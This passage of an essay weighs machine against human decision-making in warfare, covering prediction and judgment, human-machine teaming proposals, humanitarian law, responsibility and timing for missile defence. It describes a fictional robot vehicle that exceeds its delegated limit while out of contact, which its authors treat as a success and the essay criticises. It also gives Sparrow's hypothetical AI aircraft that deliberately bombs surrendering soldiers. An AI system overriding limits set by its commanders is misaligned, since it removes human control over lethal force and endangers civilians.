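They break a decision into four components: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from data, so it covers recognising what is in a photograph as well as forecasting. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. These components correspond to the four stages of Boyd's loop. At the airbase, the radar return is the data, "95 percent likely to be hostile" is a prediction, and launching the missile is the action. Judgment is deciding how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner compared with letting a bomber through.

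A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why the prediction can't settle the matter by itself. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *b* the damage prevented by shooting down a hostile aircraft, and *c* the harm done by shooting down a harmless one. Firing does more good than harm, on average, when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

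If killing an airliner full of passengers is 10 times as bad as letting the bomber through, the crew should fire only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If it is 50 times as bad, perhaps because the two countries are close to a ceasefire, the crew should fire only when *p* is above 50/51, or about 98 percent. If the computer gives the same prediction of 95 percent in both cases, the crew should fire in the first and hold fire in the second.

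Machine learning has made prediction cheaper. When the price of a good falls, people want more of whatever goes with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's example is that cheap bread increases the demand for butter. In the same way, cheaper prediction increases the demand for data and judgment. The invented numbers show how this can happen. With a poor radar that can't get beyond 50 percent, the crew holds its fire whether the ratio is 10 or 50, so there is no point in working out which is right. With a better system that gets to 95 percent, the decision depends on which ratio is right.

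But this doesn't always hold. If prediction improves again, to 99.9 percent, the crew fires at either ratio, so weighing the two errors carefully again makes no difference to the decision. (Someone still has to decide whether shooting down a definitely hostile aircraft is a good idea, which is a political question and may be a hard one.) The economic theory behind the argument has another limit. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a person choosing between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the situation and takes hard thought to work out. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment reinforce each other only "as long as judgment is not too difficult". If nobody can say what the risky action would be worth, knowing the situation better may not help much. An air-defence officer may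 be even worse off, because holding fire isn't a safe action either.

Much of this argument depends on its last step, the claim that good data and sound judgment are both hard to obtain in war. Lindsay contrasts war with the work of the mining company Rio Tinto, as Georgia Tech reported in 2022. The company's self-driving trucks move material along known routes, with plentiful, predictable data and no enemy changing the roads. In war, data are patchy and the other side tries to falsify them. Judgment is difficult because aims and limits are political, and allies, generals and elected leaders may disagree about them.

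The quality of data and the clarity of judgment vary from task to task, however, and Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier paper for the Brookings Institution, combine them in a table:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage. Example: logistics and administration | Automation is risky. Example: targeting, where errors may follow |
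| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together. Example: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage. Example: strategy and command |

The top right cell is dangerous because a weapon there has a clear goal, such as destroying enemy tanks, but too little reliable information to tell a tank from a tractor, and it will pursue the goal anyway. In the bottom left cell there is plenty of data, but its meaning changes with the mission, so people have to notice when last week's data no longer applies.

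The table puts some lethal automation in the safest cell, although Goldfarb and Lindsay's own example for that cell is paperwork. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in another foreword to Wright and colleagues' book, writes that AI is excellent at defending against incoming missiles because the problem is narrow and there is plenty of information. He adds that many military problems are neither narrow nor rich in information, such as how to share out scarce resources when the networks that carry the information are unreliable.

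Whether people can specify the judgment in advance also affects who gets to decide. When they can, one judgment at the top can govern thousands of machine decisions, which gives headquarters more power. Power moves down the ranks when someone has to make a new judgment with each prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so software could handle both, but treatment for diabetes or depression varies a great deal with the patient and still needs a doctor.

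Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most military cases to be like diabetes. US Marine general Charles Krulak wrote in 1999 of the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose choices on one street could have political consequences for the whole campaign. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI will make such soldiers' jobs even more demanding, because they will have to understand the politics, judge whether the data behind a prediction are good, and fix the software when it breaks. Those are heavy demands on a junior soldier, and they conflict with the hope that machines will ease a manpower shortage.

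If software becomes good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem by using new tactics, poisoning the data or putting targets where attacking them will cause a scandal. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but says that spoofing and corrupted data will often leave it without enough good information to prevent surprise attacks. Because enemies adapt, Goldfarb and Lindsay think that wars fought with AI may turn out long and indecisive. Kendall and the Cipher Brief essay describe almost the opposite, with the faster side winning quickly. Both views could be right about different fights, since a missile attack on a ship lasts minutes and an insurgency can last decades.

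The argument seems strongest as a warning about data. It is weaker when it concludes that people become more important because judgment becomes more valuable, since that follows only if people keep supplying the judgment. A machine trained on thousands of a commander's past choices might predict the next one fairly well, and part of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment would then have become prediction. Lindsay seems aware of this. He told Georgia Tech that machines have already taken over much of military action, data collection and now prediction. He also asked when people would automate judgment too, or whether some parts of it can't be automated, questions that only tests of machine judgment can answer.

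### A wrong decision in Khowst

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an account by a former US Army Ranger, shows how hard it is for a person to make decisions in combat with sparse data. In August 2009, Ramos was in a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours in, his platoon had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

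This is strange evidence for keeping people in charge, because a person made the mistake. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision as well. In close combat, he argues, soldiers have to work out what people intend, and more computing power won't give machines that ability. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window might be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. He would allow autonomous weapons in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude.

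The incident supports only part of this. All of Ramos's sources agreed, and a machine with the same inputs would probably have fired too, though a better-informed human might not have. The problem was mostly bad data, which makes the incident a good case for decision support. It offers little evidence about whether a machine with good data would judge worse than a tired lieutenant or captain twenty hours into a battle.

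As soon as Ramos heard what had happened, he told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it, something a machine couldn't have done. That matters a good deal to people who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, but it is a different reason for leaving the decision to a person from the one in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table.

### Handlers, commanders and checkpoints

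People and machines have different strengths, but an army still has to decide how to organise them. Several writers proposed arrangements in 2026, and they disagree about what the person should do.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers should think of an autonomous system as a handler thinks of a dog. Armies have long used dogs that are well trained and reliable but may still do something unexpected. Handlers can't see inside a dog's head, but they manage because they know the animal. Wood thinks the same applies to software too complicated for anyone to follow. In his view, familiarity matters more than transparency. A tank commander, for example, can feel that something is wrong with the vehicle before an engineer could say what it is.

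Handlers would be present for most of a system's life. During training they would see the data and the system's mistakes, and try to trick or break it to learn where it fails. In the field they would decide when to "take off the leash", and they could refuse if an attack looked too dangerous for civilians. Afterwards they would help technicians find out what went wrong, and would have some say in retraining. They would also be responsible for what the system did, as the handler of an attack dog is for a bite. Wood means this to answer the worry that nobody is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person.

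Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy one at a time, while a fault in networked software, or an enemy's interference with it, can spread to many weapons at once. Soldiers also get attached to robots. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a damaged robot in tears, asking the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Risking soldiers' lives to save a robot defeats much of its purpose. As a partial solution, he proposes pairing the handler with a particular program and loading that program into replaceable bodies.

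Unlike a dog, software can also change overnight with an update, which makes some of the handler's familiarity out of date. And a handler usually works with one dog, while the unit with 400 drones and 20 operators would have 20 drones to each handler. If the drones all run the same program, a handler may be able to get to know it, but not twenty situations at once. Wood's proposal therefore suits a few capable machines working closely with soldiers better than a swarm.

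Treaty negotiators and ethicists have long discussed "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have real and not merely formal control over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take this to mean direct supervision with the ability to intervene. They object that such supervision depends on communications links that an enemy can jam and that it wastes the machine's autonomy. They would replace it with something like mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and let them work out how.

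Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier from a battle to a field hospital. It offers the commander a fast and exposed route, a partly covered one, and a slow and well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and orders it to report if its exposure rises above set limits or if a detour adds more than 5 percent to the journey. On the way it raises too much dust, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 percent, which is within its authority, so it only sends a message. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the way around would add 7 percent. It requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when the message arrives.

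This example helpfully shows in numerical terms how to delegate, but it also shows the main problem. The vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because it followed the commander's intent. Doing so makes a robot ambulance a little late, but an armed robot that reinterprets its limits while out of contact may attack something its commander would have spared. A designer could avoid this by making some limits absolute, so that losing contact can never allow the robot to add targets.

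Hepworth and colleagues also go through the principles of mission command to see which suit machines. They rule out mutual trust because a machine can't trust its commander, though the commander can have confidence in it. They accept commander's intent, mission orders and risk acceptance, and they accept initiative and shared understanding within bounds. In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker had answered "yes and no" for most of these. Hepworth and colleagues' more generous verdict relies heavily on the invented story, and they concede that a real system would need the commander's intent in a form a machine can act on.

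They would probably be wary of Wood's comparison to dogs. They imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers take this for affection and start to treat the vehicle like the platoon's dog, but the cause is a quirk in how the software weighs familiar data. Soldiers who think the vehicle is fond of the sergeant will guess wrong about what it does next. Wood could reply that a handler who had been through the training would know about the quirk. That seems fair, though it also suggests that the training would be enough without the comparison to a dog.

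The third proposal concentrates on where people step in. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University that gives only their own views, call their model Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. Machines would provide speed, scale and prediction, and people would provide context, judgment and accountability. They set out five levels of autonomy, each with its own danger and its own remedy:

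| Level | The machine | The person | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and check every output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Decides, relying on the machine | Too few options, and early bias | Question the model's assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watches and intervenes | Passive monitoring | Fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews |
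| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Designs and authorises in advance | Nobody is clearly responsible | Built-in ethical limits and clear accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself | Sets strategy, away from the action | Escalation and unclear command | Testing before use, and limits in doctrine |

Like Parasuraman and his colleagues, Annett and Giordano use levels of autonomy, but they put more weight on Bode's worry that software shapes a decision before an officer sees it. They would require human approval at defined points of escalation, outputs people can understand, and logs investigators can audit. Commanders could raise or lower the level of autonomy depending on the mission and the risk.

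That last feature will be hard to use. High-risk missions are supposed to get more human involvement and urgent ones more autonomy, but responding to a missile attack on a city is both high-risk and urgent. Annett and Giordano call for safeguards in urgent cases but don't specify them. They also overstate present policy when they write that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

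All of these are designs on paper. None of the three comes with a trial comparing units that use it with units that don't.

### When the machines improve

The obvious objection to this approach is that lists of human strengths go out of date. Of the six human strengths on Fitts's own list, four are now either lost or seriously in doubt. Machines detect signals far too faint for human senses, so an army that had built its air defences around the human eye would have had to start again. Machines also store and retrieve enormous amounts of information and recognise many patterns of light and sound at least as well as people do, and machine learning is itself a form of inductive reasoning. Only improvisation and judgment are left as reasonable candidates.

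Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on human error, made a more basic criticism in 2002. As de Winter and Dodou report it, they rejected the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". Giving a task to a computer fills a gap in what people can do, but it also creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people, often unexpected ones. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make the machine work well with people instead of asking who does what.

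Supporters can reply that the method still works when the list is out of date. Designers can compare how well people and machines currently do each task, assign it, see how this affects the people involved, and repeat the process when the technology changes. De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts on similar grounds. They treat his list as an approximate scientific theory whose main claim is that it makes sense to automate a function when machines surpass humans at it. When machines overtake people at recognising patterns, this changes which functions it makes sense to automate, but it doesn't refute the claim.

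The reply is good, but it concedes more than its supporters may like. If the method is to give each task to whichever does it better, Hill and Gerras can accept it too, because they expect machines to do every task better eventually. The method doesn't guarantee that judgment and creativity stay with people, so anyone who says they should has to keep showing that people are better at them. Dekker and Woods's point also raises a problem for supporters. If working together changes both partners, we can't predict how well the pair will do from how well each does alone, so we need experiments on teams.

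## The case that law and morality require a human decision

The third position holds that a person must make the decision to use force even if a machine would decide better, so experiments on teams can't settle it. Many of its supporters also expect machines to decide worse, but that is a separate argument. Sharkey's objection that robots can't tell civilians from fighters, for example, is about accuracy, and better sensors could resolve it. Other objections don't depend on accuracy. If engineers built a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any soldier, some of the legal case would disappear, but most of the moral case would remain.

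### A lorry beside a school

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on anyone who attacks. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets them out, and they also bind states as customary law.

- *Distinction.* Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time.
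- *Proportionality.* Attackers must not go ahead if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions.* Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, give warning where they can, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

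Suppose a drone's camera shows a flatbed lorry beside a school at ten on a weekday morning. The enemy has been borrowing lorries from local farmers to carry shells to guns firing on a town. Each of the attacker's duties requires some measurement and some evaluation.

| Duty | Measurement | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | How closely the lorry's shape, heat and route match those of lorries seen at an ammunition dump | Whether it is helping the enemy to fight now, and how much doubt is too much |
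| Proportionality | The weapon's blast, the strength of the school's walls and the number of children inside | How much destroying the shells would help, and whether the expected deaths are excessive for that gain |
| Precautions | When the school closes, and which weapons are in range | Whether the army can afford to wait or to risk a closer look |

Software might estimate that a large bomb would kill twelve civilians, a small missile would kill two, and the same missile would kill none if fired after the children go home. Armed forces already make such estimates by a formal method, which accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that civilians are inside (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013, *Out of the Loop*). Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that a machine could make these estimates.

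If the small missile would destroy the lorry equally well, these figures rule out the large bomb. This is the easy part of proportionality that Sharkey described. The hard part depends on how much the shells matter. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that destroying a command post brings more military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, even if the strike kills five civilians in both cases.

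The principle of distinction also requires evaluation. A lorry that has delivered shells and gone back to carrying vegetables is a civilian object again, though it may look the same on camera.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that people must make these value judgements. That doesn't follow from the difference between measuring and evaluating alone, because a machine might apply an evaluation that a person made earlier, or even make one of its own.

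### Who has to obey the law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the law can work only through what human beings decide and do, because states and armed groups are abstractions. Some of the rules on precautions expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can carry out technical tasks, but a person has to decide whether an attack is lawful and answer for that decision.

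Users of autonomous weapons can't easily judge in advance whether a strike will be lawful, because they don't know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. When activating it, that person must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. An officer could manage this for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea for ten minutes. For a drone that flies over a city for six hours attacking lorries, the officer would have to foresee whether a lorry might be near a school or carrying vegetables rather than military supplies.

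People are harder still, because their legal status can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Some states regard a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses the law's protection if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell them.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC had recommended both bans by 2021, as Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* reported. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long, how widely and how often they could strike, and require supervision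 by someone able to intervene.

The ICRC's conditions are less strict than "a human must decide" suggests, because they don't require a person to approve each shot. Phalanx could probably meet them when it fires at missiles at sea with an officer watching.

Schmitt and Thurnher agree that the duties fall on people, but they think people can discharge them in advance, by choosing where to launch a weapon, how to program it and when to change its settings remotely. A commander might let a weapon attack a tank if the attack is expected to kill no more than one civilian, which they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. If even one civilian death would be too many, the commander shouldn't use that weapon. They add that the law expects soldiers to be reasonable rather than perfect, and that it would be wrong to expect more of machines. Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems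 and proportionality* (2015) takes a similar position, accepting that nobody could yet delegate the proportionality analysis to a machine but denying that this makes every use of such weapons unlawful.

This reply is fairly convincing about proportionality but less so about distinction. In the lorry example, a commander could set the limit for lorries at zero civilians, and the weapon would then hold its fire beside the school whatever the lorry was carrying. The army would pass up some good targets, which the law allows. But the limit works only if the weapon can tell that children are in the building, and it doesn't help the weapon tell whether the lorry is carrying shells or vegetables.

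Both sides agree that the human assessment comes before the launch, but they disagree mainly about how much a person can foresee. Better machines would narrow that disagreement, so the legal argument depends on accuracy more than it first appears to.

### The responsibility gap

Another argument is about who can be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It doesn't malfunction or misidentify them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

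1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if, typically, nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and a machine that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
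4. The commander isn't responsible, because orders influence what the machine chooses but don't determine it.
5. The machine isn't responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody is responsible, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow gives two reasons for the opening premise. The first is that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. The second is that the consequences would be disastrous if courts could never identify anyone to prosecute.

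He takes the idea of punishing a machine seriously. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. If it could, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be much less reason to send it to war in a soldier's place. The claim that machines can't be held responsible is still common. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, support it with a line from an IBM training manual, that a computer "can never be held accountable".

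The premise about the commander is much more doubtful. Sparrow accepts that officers who use existing autonomous weapons are responsible in the same way as officers who fire long-range artillery knowing that some shells will go astray. He thinks this will change when machines really choose their own targets. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

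But people don't usually excuse an officer who hands a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village. They blame the officer more because he couldn't control what the child would do. The philosopher Michael Robillard rejects the responsibility gap altogether. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) reports his conclusion that there are "no killer robots, just us".

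The law already has several ways to assign responsibility when the person who caused a death isn't the only one to blame, or isn't to blame at all.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine doesn't clearly apply to autonomous weapons, because a machine can't commit a crime, although some lawyers have proposed a version that would. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it ignores surrender is still guilty, because of the decision to launch it. Convicting anyone is harder after a first massacre that nobody had reason to expect. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, warns that proving the mental element required for conviction, such as intent, may then be impossible.

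Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its armed forces do whether or not any individual is guilty, so the state that launched the aircraft would owe reparations for the dead soldiers. That closes much of the legal gap, but it doesn't satisfy Sparrow, who thinks a person must be answerable.

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. It applies more readily to a faulty sensor than to a risk that the manufacturer disclosed and the army accepted. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling also protects military contractors who follow government-approved specifications and disclose the dangers they know about. Even a successful claim only provides compensation and does not find any person guilty.

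This leaves the deaths that nobody intended and nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary wars have those too, as Sparrow admits, and his objection applies only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would remove most weapons of that kind. The responsibility gap seems real, but small enough for regulation to handle.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what a machine does. That is fairer than blaming whichever operator was on duty, who may have had little control. But accepting responsibility doesn't give the senior person any more control over the machine.

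### Death by machine

The dignity argument is about how autonomous weapons treat the people they kill. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that these weapons could obey the law at least as well as soldiers do, but still object to them. They discuss one common version of the dignity argument, which holds that a machine treats a human being as an object because it can't understand or value the life it takes. If this is right, the machine wrongs the people it kills even when they are lawful targets and nobody else is hurt. They also quote Peter Asaro, who holds that justice depends on human reason and can't be delegated to an automated process.

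One objection is that shells and mines don't understand the value of life either. In his later paper *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to convey respect for enemy fighters. A reply in the same journal called this distinction illusory.

Mines pose little difficulty for defenders of the dignity argument, because many of them object to mines too. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and most states agreed in 1997 to ban the anti-personnel kind.

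Artillery is harder to deal with. The usual reply is that a gunner, not the shell, decides to fire at that place at that moment, and could refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on this freedom to refuse. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but doesn't oblige them to, and soldiers sometimes spare people whom a machine that attacked every lawful target would fire on. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had the chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench holding up his trousers, but he didn't fire, partly because a man in that state was visibly "a fellow-creature".

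Programmers could write a rule to spare half-dressed men, and a machine with lenient rules might even spare people more often than soldiers do. But Shany and Shereshevsky value a person's ability to change course at the last moment, perhaps for reasons nobody foresaw, and a rule can't provide that.

This argument identifies something that a sniper has and a machine lacks. It applies less well to a gunner who fires at map coordinates twenty kilometres away and never sees the people there. The gunner can refuse the order, but so can an officer told to send a tank-hunting drone over the same spot for ten minutes. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that hunt people where a soldier would have seen them, or that stay active long after launch. It is weak against a drone that an officer sends to a chosen spot for a few minutes, much as a gunner would fire a shell there.

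### If the machine kills fewer people

If soldiers would kill ten civilians in 100 attacks and machines would kill four in the same attacks, people who still insist on using soldiers have to justify the six additional deaths.

The law may not support them. The duty of precautions requires attackers to choose the means that will cause the least harm to civilians, as long as they don't give up military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a ban would let an army lawfully use the more harmful weapon because the less harmful one was unavailable. The ICRC concludes from the same duty that attackers may have to choose a weapon that a person can call off. But that follows only if being able to call it off would reduce the harm, and in this example it wouldn't.

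The case then rests mainly on the moral arguments, and their supporters disagree about how strong they are. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* holds that the enduring arguments apply however sophisticated the technology is. Sparrow's 2007 argument makes no exception for accurate weapons. He notes that a child assassin might kill the right person more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but he still thinks it wrong to use the child. Shany and Shereshevsky claim only to have made autonomous weapons harder to justify on practical grounds, so the weapons might still be acceptable if they saved enough lives. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because the freedom not to shoot mainly protects enemy soldiers, whereas the six people who die in this example are civilians.

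Many supporters of human decision-making use the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and it has probably spread partly because it is vague. On a broad reading, people exercise control when they design a weapon or decide where to send it. Shany and Shereshevsky define it more narrowly, requiring that an operator be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the attack. Their definition covers a human on the loop as well as a human in the loop. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC argued that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty never uses the words.

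People who agree on the phrase still disagree on several points. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Sparrow is less sure that leaving the final decision to a person solves the problem. He asks whether a pilot is still responsible for shooting down an aircraft that software wrongly marked as hostile.

The ICRC's proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow those that target tanks and warships, which have people inside. This distinction makes sense as a way to avoid mistakes, because a tank remains a military object while a soldier on foot may be trying to surrender. But it is an odd way to protect human dignity, because a machine that kills a tank's crew can't understand what a life is either.

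*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a position paper from the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, also calls for a ban on anti-personnel systems. It warns that the treaty talks in Geneva have focused increasingly on compliance with international law, and that this may downplay the broader importance of human control. The worry is reasonable, because if compliance were the only reason to keep people in control, that reason would disappear once a machine complied better without them.

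## Whether there is time for a human to decide

A duty to have a person decide is of little use if the missile arrives before the person can do so. Kendall's remark that a force with a human in the loop will lose assumes that war mostly leaves people too little time to decide. Simple arithmetic is enough to check this assumption in several cases.

### From the horizon to the ship

The hardest case for human control is a warship attacked by a missile that flies just above the waves. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. If the radar is *h*₁ metres above the sea and the missile is *h*₂ metres above it, the radar can first see the missile at a distance of about

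*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres.

The factor of 4.12 accounts for ordinary air bending radar waves slightly downwards. With the radar at 25 metres and the missile at 5 metres, *d* is 4.12 × (5 + 2.24), or about 30 kilometres.

A US Navy training text, *SHIP SELF-DEFENSE SYSTEM (SSDS)*, lists some anti-ship missiles that fly at 0.9 times the speed of sound and others that exceed twice the speed of sound. A slower missile, flying at 306 metres per second, covers 30 kilometres in about 97 seconds. A faster one, at 850 metres per second, takes about 35 seconds.

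The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a firm track, the ship's interceptor averages 700 metres per second, and the captain wants to stop the missile 10 kilometres out to leave time for a second shot if the first misses. With these invented numbers, the time divides up as follows:

| | Missile at 306 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 97 s | 35 s |
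| Last 10 km, kept in reserve | −33 s | −12 s |
| Interceptor's flight out to 10 km | −14 s | −14 s |
| Establishing a track | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for the decision | 45 s | 4 s |

In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) put the time for a typical manual decision at 15 seconds. They were engineers at Johns Hopkins University who worked on the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's radars to its guns, missiles and decoys. If a decision takes that long, an officer could approve a shot at the slower missile with half a minute to spare, but would be far too late for the faster one. Their own example allows even less time, because the missile takes only 20 seconds to get from the horizon to the ship.

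The captain could give up the reserve and rely on a single shot, but that would be dangerous. If each shot has a probability *p* of stopping a missile, the ship gets *m* shots at each missile, and *n* missiles are coming, the probability of stopping them all is

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*]^*n*,

assuming that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Take four missiles and shots that work 80 percent of the time. With three shots at each missile, the ship stops the whole raid 97 percent of the time. With two shots this falls to 85 percent, and with one to 41 percent. A pause for approval that costs the ship one shot in three therefore makes it about five times as likely that something gets through.

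The 30-kilometre range can increase, however. The naval policy site CIMSEC notes that in some weather radar waves follow the surface of the sea, so a ship's radar can detect a low missile many miles beyond the usual horizon. But in one of the tests that Prengaman and colleagues describe, such weather also produced false alarms from echoes several hundred miles away. Another ship or an aircraft can also pass on a warning. A navy can therefore give its officers somewhat more time to decide by using better sensors.

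### Deciding before the missile appears

A person still makes a decision when the threat is a fast missile, but has to make it earlier, when choosing whether to switch on automatic mode and with what settings. On ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, officers do this through "doctrine statements", which are sets of conditions they assign to particular sectors around the ship. In an example from Prengaman and colleagues, the system may automatically fire up to two missiles at an unidentified radar track moving at 500 knots or more if the track meets the other conditions, but it needs human approval to use decoys. Most airliners cruise a little below 500 knots, so whoever sets that speed is helping to decide whether the system can fire at an airliner, perhaps hours before one comes near.

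Officers can also choose how sure the system must be that a track is real. On a "sensitive" setting, it fires sooner but makes more mistakes. The Navy's engineers limited how often each kind of mistake may happen, allowing 10 false bursts from the gun and one false missile launch for every 100 false recommendations to fire. The actual rates are classified. Prengaman and colleagues acknowledge that a fast reaction brings the risk of a wrong engagement "with little or no time for intervention".

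Leaving the system off can also get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to a timeline on the naval history site Station HYPO, the crew had two minutes from the first launch to impact. A lookout saw the launch but took it for something on the surface. With a minute left, the officer in charge of the ship's weapons allowed the crew to put the Phalanx gun on standby, but not to let it fire. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the officer, and the missile hit seconds later.

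Two minutes should have been enough by the arithmetic above. The crew lost them to misunderstandings, which is normal for people who don't yet know that they are under attack. Automatic mode might have saved the ship. But the next year, in the same waters, the Vincennes shot down an airliner, and a captain who left a gun in automatic mode for a whole patrol among civilian aircraft would risk something similar. A captain can take days to make the hard choice between those risks.

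### How many drones one person can run

Advocates of automation also argue from scale. Even if each decision is slow enough for a person, one person may face too many of them. Engineers have a simple formula for the number of vehicles that one operator can handle, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds. The operator can help four other drones before the first needs help again, so one operator can handle 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or five drones. More autonomy raises this number quickly. If each drone can fly alone for ten minutes, one operator can handle 41.

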